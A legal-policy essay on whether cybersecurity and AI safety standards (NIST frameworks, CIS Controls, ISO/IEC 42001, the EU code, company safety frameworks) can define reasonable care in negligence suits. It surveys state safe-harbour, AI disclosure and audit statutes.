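California requires businesses to use "reasonable security procedures and practices" to protect personal information. In the California Department of Justice's *California Data Breach Report* (2016), Attorney General Kamala Harris came close to defining the phrase. She called the twenty CIS Controls a minimum for every organisation that holds personal information, and wrote that failing to implement all those that apply "constitutes a lack of reasonable security".

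Her office had reviewed 657 breaches from 2012 to 2015, which exposed more than 49 million records. When attackers exploited a software flaw, a fix had nearly always been publicly available for more than a year. Strong encryption could have protected 2.7 million people whose data was on lost or stolen laptops and other portable devices. Under the Hand formula, the case for a minimum list is strong because these precautions were cheap and the danger was well known.

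The report's wording was much firmer than its legal status. Harris's office added a notice that it was not legal advice or state policy. No legislature had adopted the list, so leaving out a control would not be negligence per se. A plaintiff's expert could still cite the report as evidence of what well-informed people considered basic. The defendant could reply that the control did not suit its systems, or that the Center for Internet Security has since reorganised the list into eighteen controls.

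### Data-breach lawsuits

People whose data is stolen often sue the company that held it. Many of their complaints contain an almost identical paragraph, which alleges that the defendant failed to meet the minimum standards of the NIST framework and the CIS Controls. The paragraph then lists subcategory codes from the NIST framework. Lawyers usually file before they know how the hackers got in, so they include every code that might be relevant.

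Such paragraphs can help a complaint survive an early motion to dismiss, when the judge accepts the alleged facts as true and can find the claim of carelessness plausible without deciding what the framework required. Most of the surviving cases settle. Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025) lists 2024 settlements of $65 million by a hospital network and $30 million by the genetic testing company 23andMe. As a result, there is little case law on what any one NIST provision required of a particular defendant.

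Courts have disagreed about whether organisations owe a duty to protect data. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), employees of a hospital system alleged that it had stored their data without proper encryption, firewalls or authentication. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that an employer that collects such data must take reasonable care to protect it. A year later, Georgia's highest court found no such duty in a case against the state's labour department, where an employee had accidentally emailed out a spreadsheet of personal details. A plaintiff cannot use a technical standard to prove negligence in a state that recognises no such duty.

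Some plaintiffs argue that weak security is negligence per se because it violates section 5 of the FTC Act. A federal judge in Georgia allowed this claim against the credit bureau Equifax in 2019, but other courts have rejected it. The courts that rejected it have the better argument, because a ban on "unfair" practices does not specify what a company has to do. *LabMD* shows how much people can still disagree about what the ban requires, even after a regulator has tried to apply it.

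The NIST framework can also be an awkward test of breach of duty. One subcategory in version 1.1 reads simply "Data-at-rest is protected". If this were taken literally, any theft of stored data would prove the company had failed, however careful it was. A good expert would have to identify a precaution the company should have taken, perhaps by following the framework's references to more detailed documents such as NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls.

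A company's own profiles may be more useful to the plaintiff. Suppose a current profile records that the sales team's laptops are unencrypted, the target profile calls for encryption, and two years later a thief steals one. The profiles would show that the company knew about the weakness and thought it worth fixing. Like Wal-Mart's employee manual, though, they would not settle what reasonable care required.

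### How Ohio's safe harbour works

Ohio was the first state to protect companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity framework. Governor John Kasich signed the law in August 2018, two months after *LabMD*, and it is codified in the Ohio Revised Code as *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*. It provides an affirmative defence, so a company sued over a data breach must prove four things to use it.

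1. It had a written cybersecurity programme with administrative, technical and physical safeguards, and it complied with that programme.
2. It designed the programme to keep the information confidential, guard against anticipated threats, and prevent unauthorised access likely to lead to identity theft or fraud.
3. The programme's scale suited the company's size, activities and resources, the sensitivity of the information, and the cost of security tools.
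4. The programme "reasonably conforms" to the current version of a recognised framework.

To qualify for Ohio's legal defence, a company can follow the NIST framework, NIST's more detailed catalogues of controls, the federal programme for assessing cloud services, the CIS Controls, the ISO/IEC 27000 family, or a combination of these. A company subject to certain federal laws, such as the security rules for health information, can instead comply with all of those rules. The payment card standard counts only alongside a framework from the main list. When a standards body revises a framework, companies have a year to conform to the new version. NIST and private organisations can therefore change the conditions of the defence without another vote in the legislature.

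The statute does not explain how closely a programme must follow a framework to "reasonably conform"; its section on conformance only lists the acceptable documents and repeats the phrase. Presumably a company can miss a minor provision without losing the defence. Conformity with the NIST framework is harder to define because each company sets its own targets. *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*, a note by the law firm Vorys, warns that NIST's frameworks have no standard certification, which may make conformity difficult to prove. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate would be easier to show a jury. The statute still uses a title for the framework that NIST dropped in 2024, but a court would probably apply the statute to version 2.0 because it refers to the current version.

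Much of Ohio's wording resembles the order in *LabMD*, which also required administrative, technical and physical safeguards suited to the company's size, activities and data. The vagueness of that wording hurt the FTC in *LabMD* because the agency would have had to prove a violation, whereas in Ohio it hurts the company, which has to prove that it qualifies.

A company that proves this defence defeats any tort claim, brought under Ohio law or in an Ohio court, alleging that a failure to use reasonable security caused the breach. The defence does not cover contract claims or stop the FTC from enforcing federal law. Companies that protect only a narrower class of personal information get a correspondingly narrower defence. The law does not create a new right to sue companies that have no programme.

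The consumer group Privacy Rights Clearinghouse objected in *New Ohio Law Leaves Residents Unprotected* that the law lets companies avoid compensating victims and encourages a race to the bottom. The first point is correct, since a customer can lose the claim even after proving harm. The second is less convincing, because a company with poor security has to improve it to qualify. But once a company qualifies, Ohio tort law gives it little reason to do more than the framework recommends.

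### Variations in other states

Later laws differ in how much liability they remove and what they require in return. The table draws mainly on Quinn Emanuel's comparison, and the Utah exception comes from Workplace Privacy Report's *Utah Is the 2nd State to Create a Safe Harbor for Companies* (2021).

| State and year | Protection | Main condition or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, 2021 | Affirmative defence, much like Ohio's | A company may design its own reasonable programme, but loses the defence if it knew of the threat that caused the breach and did not act in reasonable time |
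| Connecticut, 2021 | No punitive damages | Companies have six months to adopt revisions, and gross negligence removes the protection |
| Iowa, 2023 | Affirmative defence | Security spending must at least equal the "maximum probable loss" |
| Tennessee, 2024 | No liability in class actions | Gross negligence or wilful misconduct removes the protection, and the company need not follow any framework |
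| Texas, 2025 | No punitive damages | Only businesses with fewer than 250 employees qualify |

Utah's exception for known threats is a sensible addition. Without one, a company could ignore a specific warning and still keep its defence, as long as its programme conformed to a framework on paper. Texas adjusts its requirements to the size of the business. The smallest firms need only basic measures such as password rules and staff training, and medium-sized ones can use the simplest tier of the CIS Controls.

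Iowa's condition resembles the Hand formula but may require more spending. According to Wilson Elser's *States Enact Safe Harbor Laws That Provide Affirmative Defenses*, a company must spend at least as much on security as the possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose a company without any protection faces an expected loss of $5 million a year, and $1 million of security would reduce it to $1 million. Hand's formula would not require the company to spend another $4 million to prevent the remaining $1 million of loss. Iowa would require the full $5 million, unless the company may calculate its probable loss after counting the protection it already has. A business that spends sensibly could therefore fail to qualify.

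Some states require only reasonable security. National Law Review lists Oregon among them, and Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* describes an Oklahoma law, in force since January 2026, that requires "reasonable safeguards" and notice of any breach. Such a condition adds little to negligence law, because a company that took reasonable care should win a negligence case anyway. A law that names a framework at least gives the company something to check its security against before a breach.

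Not every state has followed Ohio. The governors of Florida and West Virginia vetoed safe-harbour bills in 2024. Florida's governor objected that the bill would encourage companies to do the minimum.

### Whether the laws have changed anything

Ohio's legislative analysts expected the law to discourage some lawsuits and help courts dispose of others quickly. Seven years later, Quinn Emanuel's comparison listed no case in which a court had decided whether a company qualified. This is only weak evidence that companies rarely use the defence, because they may rely on it in settlement talks, which leave no public ruling. But the defence is hard to win early because the company has to prove facts about its programme that the plaintiff will dispute, so it may have to go through expensive discovery first.

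It is also unclear whether the laws have improved security. The closest evidence is on laws that require companies to tell people about a breach. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) found essentially no effect on the number of breaches, across different types of firm, breach and law. It suggested that inconsistent rules and poor public information might explain this. The result may not apply to safe harbours, which offer a more direct reward, but it is a reason not to assume that an incentive works because it looks sensible. *Carrot Beats Stick* (Curtiss, 2026) nevertheless argues for more safe-harbour incentives and traces the idea to Ohio.

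A good test would compare how quickly similar companies in Ohio and neighbouring states adopted the listed frameworks. This comparison could still miss an effect, because large companies usually run one security programme for the whole country, and a legal defence in one state may not be enough reason to change it.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

NIST built its AI Risk Management Framework on the same pattern of functions, categories and subcategories, so an AI developer could have the same difficulty proving that it "complied". Bryan Choi makes a related criticism of NIST's guidance on software. Published guidance could also help show that an AI developer had fair warning of a danger, as in *Wyndham*. A regulator that ordered "reasonable" safety testing without naming any tests would risk having the order vacated, as happened to the FTC in *LabMD*.

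The comparison between cybersecurity and AI is weaker for precautions. Most of the breaches in the California report involved familiar weaknesses with known remedies, which thousands of organisations had tried on similar networks. For many dangerous AI behaviours, nobody has a remedy as dependable, or even an agreed way to measure the problem. A list of minimum controls for AI could cover some basics, such as protecting a model from theft, but following it would do much less to show whether the model was safe to release.

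AI may also cause different kinds of injury. Data-breach victims often struggle to show a loss that a court will compensate, although Quinn Emanuel reports that courts have become more willing to recognise identity theft. Someone physically injured by an AI system would not have that problem, but might find it harder to prove that better testing would have prevented the injury. That person would also lose far more under a law like Ohio's. Banks usually refund fraudulent card charges, so many data-breach victims recover their money without suing, but a person with a permanent disability may have no source of compensation except a lawsuit. A legislature that copied Ohio's defence for AI would therefore need much stronger evidence that the listed frameworks prevent harm.

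## What the AI standards ask for, and whether a court could measure testing against them

An AI standard can help a jury judge a developer's safety testing only if it gives jurors something to compare the testing with. A performance standard does this by setting a measurable result, usually with a test method and a pass mark. For example, federal rules for building sites require most portable stepladders to hold at least four times the heaviest load intended for them, so a ladder meant for 250 pounds must hold 1,000. Anyone with enough weights can repeat the test, and two honest experts should get the same result.

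A process standard describes how an organisation should manage risk without specifying the result it must achieve. One clause of ISO/IEC 42001, for example, requires a company to define and document how it will check its AI system and what criteria it will use. An auditor can confirm that the plan exists and that staff followed it. But a weak plan can satisfy the clause as well as a demanding one, and an auditor cannot learn from either how dangerous the model is.

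Nearly all the documents relevant to AI safety testing are process standards or looser guidance, and they differ considerably in how much they prescribe for developers.

### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

The best-known American document is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST (2023) wrote for voluntary use. It has four functions. Under "govern", a company sets policies and assigns responsibility for AI risk. Under "map", it works out how people will use the system and what harm could follow, and records the likelihood and magnitude of each possible impact. Under "measure", it tests for those harms, and under "manage", it decides how to respond, including whether to go ahead at all. The recorded likelihood and magnitude are roughly *P* and *L* in the Hand formula, so a developer that follows the framework will have its own estimates on file before any accident.

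Most of the testing content is under "measure". Developers should test a system before deployment and regularly while it operates. They should document their test sets and metrics, test in conditions similar to real use, and involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. They should also document any risk they cannot or will not measure. A plaintiff's lawyer would look for that record first, because it could show that the developer knew of a danger and chose not to test for it.

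In its firmest provision, NIST calls on developers to demonstrate that the system is safe and that its remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". Each organisation determines its own tolerance, however, so there is no common pass mark. NIST also leaves the choice of metrics and their "precise threshold values" to human judgment. It says the framework's actions are not a checklist and that organisations may select only some of the categories.

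NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). According to the framework's online edition, the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those deletions would not change most of the testing provisions.

NIST also writes profiles, which apply the framework to one technology or type of user. The overview in NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* describes the July 2024 profile on generative AI as a way to identify risks unique to that technology and choose actions to manage them. The profile covers twelve risks, including confident false answers and help with chemical and biological weapons, and suggests about two hundred actions. Several concern red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave as an attacker would. The profile goes further than the parent framework by naming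 weaknesses that a red team should look for, but it doesn't specify how long the team should look or what result is good enough.

### Later guidance on misuse and evaluation

NIST's most detailed treatment of adversarial testing is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a second public draft from the agency's U.S. AI Safety Institute. It covers deliberate misuse of powerful models, such as using them to develop weapons or attack computer networks, and excludes accidents. It would therefore be a poor fit for a case about a chatbot that gave a patient the wrong dose.

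Under the draft, developers should evaluate dangerous capabilities during and after training. They can begin with cheap automated tests, but should move to more expensive and precise ones if the first results are inconclusive or suggest a danger. They should also try to get the best performance out of the model by adjusting prompts, adding software tools or training it further. If a real attacker could put in more effort than the evaluators did, developers should allow for that when interpreting the results.

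The draft also recommends that a developer test its safeguards with an "adequately resourced" red team. The team should have relevant expertise, no incentives that conflict with its goal, and at least as much information about the model as an attacker would have. The developer should compare the team's skills, resources and time with those of the likely attackers, and make the team's task easier if the team falls short. The developer should also record who took part, how much time and access they had, and how far they got.

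The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledged that test results may not carry over to the real world, that safeguards are often "brittle", and that few techniques exist for judging whether they are adequate. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy asked the institute to add material on risk thresholds. Such thresholds would move the document towards a performance standard only if NIST set them, rather than leaving each company to set its own.

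The agency has since published several narrower documents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software can score. It conceded that consistent practices for making AI evaluations valid and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge". A separate report, announced in NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, aims to improve the statistics behind benchmark results. In November 2026, NIST (2026) proposed a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, meant to give later standards a common vocabulary. Later that month, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments until 22 February on a draft about uplift, which usually means how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. ("SI" stands for super intelligence,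 a term that recent NIST publications use.)

Red-teaming has received less attention than benchmarks. A July 2026 best-practice document by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, excludes red-teaming and the interpretation of results from its scope. An expert in a misuse case would therefore find much more recent guidance on how to run a benchmark than on how to judge whether a red team did enough.

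Two federal programmes come closer to providing measurements. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a scheme from July 2026 that tests models on data they cannot have seen in advance, starting with models that handle both images and text. It will grade performance in selected areas, according to Kelley (2026) in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. The following month, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. Both programmes could produce results that a court can compare across companies, but somebody would still have to decide what score is good enough before those results could serve as a performance standard.

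### ISO/IEC standards and the EU code

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the only one of the main AI documents that a company can be certified against. It requires a company to assess AI risks at planned intervals, assess how its systems affect people and society, audit itself, and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists thirty-eight controls, including the one on checking systems, and a company can omit any control if it justifies doing so. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. As with ISO/IEC 27001, a certificate is only indirect evidence about the product.

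ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, adapts ISO's general guidance on risk management to AI. It contains recommendations rather than requirements, so organisations can't be certified against it. ISO and IEC published a technical report on testing AI-based systems in 2020. They have since been developing a series on the subject, numbered 42119, with a part planned on red-teaming. This work could give experts an agreed description of test methods, which would help in court even without a pass mark.

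The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter for developers of the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, though EU law gives the code some legal effect. Signatories promise to run evaluations that are at least "state-of-the-art", give their evaluation teams adequate resources, and normally bring in independent outside evaluators. They must also decide in advance what level of risk they will accept and explain that choice to the regulator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

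"State of the art" is more demanding than anything in NIST's framework, because a company cannot meet it merely by following its own plan. It depends on what the best evaluators can do at the time, so an expert can testify about it. An American jury could hear that testimony, but the defendant would reply that a European code describes the best practice available, and negligence law requires only reasonable care.

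### Choi's "un-standards"

In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, Bryan Choi (2025) objects mainly to laws that treat following a NIST framework as proof of reasonable care. He argues that such documents "do not dictate any particular set of conduct", so a court cannot use them to tell careful work from careless work.

The argument rests on NIST's own history. In the 1970s and 1980s it wrote federal standards for computing, and only the narrow ones worked. NIST could certify that a compiler for the programming language COBOL, or a product using the DES encryption method, behaved exactly as specified. When it tried to standardise how software in general was checked, it could list types of test, but its most concrete advice was that each vendor should write and maintain its own testing plan. A new standard took about three years to write, or five if an outside body took part, and programmers had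 often moved on by then.

Choi thinks the agency learned from this that experts disagree on how to build good software, so it now writes frameworks that avoid the question. Almost any company can call itself an adopter without changing what it does. Choi argues that adoption usually just produces paperwork to justify existing practice. Choi also doubts that ignoring a framework shows carelessness, because there is no clear evidence that companies that ignore one have worse results.

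Hurwitz and Lu offer an answer, though they were not writing mainly about Choi. Since a technical standard is rarely conclusive in court, it doesn't have to separate careful from careless work alone. They expect AI standards to serve as anchors for expert testimony and as benchmarks in arguments about what was feasible. A developer's records can show what it looked for, what it found and what it did next, even if the standard that prompted them has no pass mark.

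Kierans and colleagues put more faith in documentation. They want the next version of NIST's framework to make companies record how they traded one risk against another, and why. But one of their examples supports Choi, because it suggests that a company can keep excellent records of the wrong tests. They cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. It found that safety problems had persisted despite formal compliance procedures because people overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge".

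Choi's criticism is a convincing argument against a law that would protect every company that adopts a framework. It is a much weaker argument against admitting the framework as evidence, because jurors can hear that a company adopted it and still decide that this proves little. They should give more weight to the company's records of how it adopted the framework than to the adoption itself.

Choi is also more hopeful about AI than about ordinary software, because AI's core methods are mathematical and so easier to measure, and because NIST could certify standard sets of test data. Choi urges NIST to find out and publish what the few leading developers actually do. That would probably help courts more than another framework, because it would give experts real practices to compare.

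### How much adversarial testing is enough?

A plaintiff injured by someone's misuse of a model will often argue that the developer should have tested its safeguards for longer or with better testers. The table shows the guidance, if any, in each document on how long to test and how skilled the testers should be.

| Document and status | What it offers on the amount of testing | Who decides what is enough | Certificate |
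|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, 2023, under revision | Test before deployment and regularly afterwards | The developer, through its own risk tolerance | No |
| NIST generative AI profile, 2024 | Red-team for named weaknesses | The developer | No |
| NIST misuse guidance, second draft, 2025 | Use an "adequately resourced" red team | The developer, by comparison with likely attackers | No |
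| ISO/IEC 42001, 2023 | Define and document checks and criteria | The developer, with an auditor reviewing the process | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 23894, 2023 | General guidance on assessing and treating risk | The developer | No |
| EU code, safety chapter, 2025 | "State-of-the-art" evaluations with adequate resources | The developer, subject to the regulator's view | No |

Suppose two developers release similar chatbots. One gives two employees three days to try to extract instructions for making a nerve agent, and they fail. The other hires eight chemists and security specialists for six weeks. They find five ways past the safeguards, and the developer closes all five. Both developers tested before release, documented the work and stayed within their own risk tolerance. Both could plausibly claim to follow NIST's framework, and both could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which is the problem Choi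 describes.

The misuse guidance separates them better. A person trying to make a nerve agent might know some chemistry and have months to work on it. An expert could compare the first developer's records with that description and explain why two employees testing for three days proved so little. The comparison still requires judgment, and the defence would call its own expert. But the experts would disagree about the attackers and the testing team, which jurors can follow, rather than about whether the testing was "appropriate".

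Counting attempts doesn't settle the matter either. If testers make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds, the upper limit on the true success rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 failed attempts, the rate could be as high as 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 successes in every million real attempts. Even this limit assumes that the testers' attempts resemble those of real attackers, who learn from each other and repeat whatever works. A success rate of 0.3 per cent might be acceptable when the request is for a rude joke but not when it is for instructions to make a nerve agent, and none of the documents in the table sets an acceptable rate for either.

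The Hand formula is more useful here, because a court can apply it to each additional week of testing. Suppose a red team finds nine serious flaws in its first week, four in the second and none in the third or fourth. A fifth week would probably find little, unless the team lacked some skill that attackers have. A developer that stopped after the first week, when the team was still finding flaws, would be much harder to defend. An expert could make this argument from the records that the misuse guidance recommends, though the guidance contains no rule about when to stop testing.

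### Company safety frameworks as custom

If the published standards do not specify how much testing is required, a court might look at what leading developers promise to do. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish similar frameworks.

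In all three, the company names capabilities that would make a model dangerous, tests for them, and ties stronger safeguards to set thresholds. By 2025 all three covered the automation of AI research and help with biological weapons. A plaintiff could use this to argue that careful developers of the most capable models test for those dangers before release. The argument would be strong against a rival that had run no such tests.

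The evidence of a custom gets weaker as the question gets more specific. The first versions of the frameworks tied testing to growth in "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. OpenAI planned to test again whenever it doubled, Anthropic whenever it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind aimed for every sixfold increase. If a model's effective compute grew eightfold during development, OpenAI would have tested about three times and the other two companies once each. The companies also differed on which risks had formal thresholds. OpenAI and Google DeepMind set thresholds for cyber attacks, while Anthropic's October 2024 policy kept the topic under investigation without one. Under *Trimarco* a custom has to be well defined, and these frameworks don't define one for the amount of testing.

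The small number of companies also makes their agreement less persuasive than a custom among many firms. Three or four companies that read each other's policies, hire each other's staff and answer to the same governments have not tested an idea independently. Hurwitz and Lu note that the industry-supported Frontier Model Forum treats identifying best practices as a top priority. Its work could make practices more uniform, but a court might then have the same doubt Justice Donohue raised about the ladder standard, that it merely records what its sponsors already do.

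The companies' promises can also depend on one another. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right, under certain conditions, to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If others did the same, one company's decision to test less could lower the whole industry's practice within months. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a jury could still find that the whole industry had failed to take reasonable care, but the plaintiff could no longer rely on industry custom.

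A court would also have to decide which companies belong to the trade. Thousands of businesses adapt existing models or build applications on them, and most could not afford six weeks of testing by a team of chemists. A small firm would argue that the frontier companies' frameworks were written for a different kind of business. That argument is fair if the firm adds a booking assistant to someone else's model, but weak if it removes a powerful model's safeguards and releases the result.

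Finally, a framework only states what a company promises to do, so a plaintiff who wants to prove a custom needs evidence of the tests that several companies actually ran. It may be easier to find one developer that tests more thoroughly than the defendant did.

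## Statutes that give AI standards legal effect

Ohio's cybersecurity law lets a company defeat a negligence claim by following a recognised framework. None of the main AI statutes in Texas, Colorado, Montana, New York, Illinois or California goes that far. Texas rewards a company for using a NIST document, but only when the state's attorney general seeks a penalty. Other states require companies to disclose how they use technical standards or to undergo outside audits, and either side could use the resulting documents in a later lawsuit. The European Union gives some technical standards more formal weight, though mainly in dealings with regulators.

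| Law | What following a technical standard earns | Who can rely on it, and where |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, TRAIGA, in force since January 2026 | Part of a defence for companies that find their own violations | A defendant, against the attorney general |
| Colorado's 2024 act, replaced before it took effect | Help in showing reasonable care, and part of a defence | A defendant, against the attorney general |
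| Colorado, SB 26-189, from January 2027 | Nothing | Nobody |
| Montana's 2025 act | Nothing, but some operators must consider NIST or ISO guidance | Nobody |
| California, SB 53, and New York, RAISE Act | Nothing, but large developers must publish how they use technical standards | Anyone can quote what they publish |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Nothing, but large developers need a yearly outside audit | Anyone can quote the published summary |
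| California, SB 813 | An audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence | Either side, in a lawsuit over harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 40 | A presumption that the system meets the Act's requirements | A provider, against regulators |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Compliance is one factor in judging whether a product is defective | Either side, in a claim for compensation |

### Texas: a defence against the attorney general

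The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (TRAIGA) prohibits a short list of harmful uses of AI. For example, nobody may develop a system with the intent of encouraging self-harm or discriminating unlawfully. The attorney general must first give a company sixty days to fix a violation. If the company doesn't, the penalty can reach $200,000 for each violation that a court considers impossible to fix.

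Under the act, a defendant can avoid liability if it discovered the violation itself through user feedback, through testing such as red-teaming, or by following a state agency's guidelines. Discovery through an internal review also counts, but only if the defendant "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk.

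The clause about NIST sits inside the list of ways to discover a violation, so the more natural reading is that it doesn't protect a company that followed the profile and found nothing wrong. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, summarised it as protecting any defendant that substantially complies with the profile, and the clumsy drafting makes that reading understandable.

TRAIGA's defence applies only in "an action under this section", which only the attorney general can bring, so it does not cover private lawsuits. If a chatbot encouraged a teenager to self-harm, the parents could sue the developer under ordinary Texas negligence law, and the developer could not use the defence. It could still show the jury that it had followed the NIST profile, as evidence of reasonable care.

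The parents could not sue for a breach of TRAIGA either, because it provides no basis for a private right of action "for a violation of this chapter or any other law". A developer might argue that "or any other law" also bars existing tort claims, but a court would probably expect the legislature to abolish those claims explicitly. The clause would be a more serious obstacle to a plaintiff who argued that a breach of TRAIGA was negligence per se.

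TRAIGA also contains a rebuttable presumption that a person "used reasonable care as required under this chapter". However, none of the chapter's prohibitions mentions reasonable care, and most depend on intent. The presumption covers only the care that the chapter requires, so it should not affect the general duty of care in tort law.

The NIST clause is less useful than Ohio's safe harbour for two other reasons. Ohio gives companies a year to adapt when a framework changes, whereas TRAIGA refers to the most recent version and allows no extra time. A company would also have to prove substantial compliance with a profile that sets no threshold for compliance.

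### Colorado: an incentive that never took effect

Colorado's 2024 act relied more heavily on technical standards. It covered AI systems that influence important decisions, such as hiring and lending, and required reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by those systems. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a business using such a system could show reasonable care by running a risk management programme consistent with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The act accepted ISO/IEC 42001 as an alternative. It also gave an affirmative defence to a company that found and cured a violation while complying with one of these frameworks. Like the Texas defence, it applied only in cases brought by the attorney general.

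The act never came into force. The legislature postponed it to June 2026, and Elon Musk's AI company x.AI challenged it in federal court. According to Lowenstein Sandler, the state's attorney general then confirmed that he would not enforce it while its replacement was pending. An executive order from President Trump against state AI laws added to the uncertainty.

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new act drops the requirements for risk programmes and annual impact assessments, which Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, describe as two of the old act's most burdensome. It also drops the references to NIST and ISO, as the statute no longer needs a framework for judging risk programmes.

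The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* relies on disclosure instead. A developer must tell the businesses that use its system about its intended uses, known harmful uses, types of training data and known limitations. Those businesses must tell people when AI materially influences an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the business must explain it and offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless x.AI's challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

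The new act states twice that complying with it is no defence to a breach of any other law, and it expressly preserves product liability claims. A developer therefore can't answer a negligence claim by showing that it made every required disclosure. The disclosures may even help the plaintiff. If a developer lists a harmful use in its documents but does nothing else about it, the list is good evidence that the developer knew of the danger.

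Colorado gave up an incentive for companies to adopt a risk management framework, but the effect of that loss is hard to judge. Companies could have set their own risk tolerance under NIST's framework, and the 2024 act containing the incentive never took effect, so nobody can measure whether it would have changed what they did.

### Duties to consider, disclose and audit

Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act mainly limits the state's power to restrict people's use of computers. One section requires operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to have a reasonable risk management policy that considers NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar document. The act gives operators no defence or presumption for complying.

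A requirement that a policy "considers" NIST's framework is weak. Suppose a water company uses AI to control chlorine levels, and the system poisons the supply. If the company had no policy, it broke the law, and its customers could argue negligence per se. If it read the framework and rejected most of the recommendations, it has arguably considered them. The customers would then have to prove in the ordinary way that the policy was unreasonable, though the framework could help an expert explain what was missing.

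California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies mainly to developers that build the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the framework must describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a similar disclosure.

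Neither law requires a developer to adopt a particular technical standard, so a company could comply while making little use of any. But if its records show that it skipped steps it had announced, a plaintiff can use the published description much as they would use an internal testing policy.

A breach of SB 53 would rarely amount to negligence per se. The attorney general enforces it through civil penalties, according to the California Legislature, and few injuries would be of the kind it aims to prevent. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks, which must involve more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One person hurt by a chatbot's bad medical advice would probably fall outside its purpose. Victims of a large attack that used a model would have a much stronger argument.

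An earlier draft of SB 53 could have produced stronger evidence. It required an independent auditor to report every year on whether each large developer followed its own safety protocol. The legislature removed that requirement. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill.

Illinois has since adopted a yearly audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, according to *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster expects the first audits in 2028. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of California's own audit bill, describes the Illinois system. Auditors get access to all the material they reasonably need and must follow "generally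 accepted auditing standards and best practices". They report whether the developer substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviation, and assess the developer's internal controls. State officials can see the full report, and the developer must publish a summary.

An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer complied with the law and its own framework, but does not judge whether the framework is good enough. A clean audit would help a developer show that it followed its plan. A plaintiff could reply, for example, that the plan allowed two days of testing for a danger that needed a month. A bad audit could do more damage to the defence, because an independent expert would have recorded the failure before anyone was hurt.

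### California's audit laws

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organisations", auditors that a state agency has recognised as expert in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

SB 813 began as a plan to protect developers from lawsuits. Fathom, the AI governance group that objected to leaving such judgments to lay jurors, sponsored the bill. In an early draft, the attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models. A developer sued because a certified model had injured someone or damaged property could have used the certification as an affirmative defence.

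The next draft replaced the defence with a presumption that the developer had used reasonable care, which a plaintiff could have rebutted, perhaps with evidence that the certifier had never tested for the danger that caused the injury. A rewrite had removed the presumption by January 2026. The rewritten bill would have set up a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

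In July, the Assembly committee proposed the wording used in the final law. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that someone has audited the system under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Under another clause, failing to comply with such a standard does not by itself create liability.

This closely matches how most American courts already treat technical standards, but it could change some trials. A judge could no longer easily exclude the audit as irrelevant. The clause also does not distinguish between negligence and strict product liability, so a developer may argue that the clause lets it tell the jury about an audit even under California's ordinary-consumer test, which normally excludes such evidence. The legislature gave no sign that it had this use of the clause in mind.
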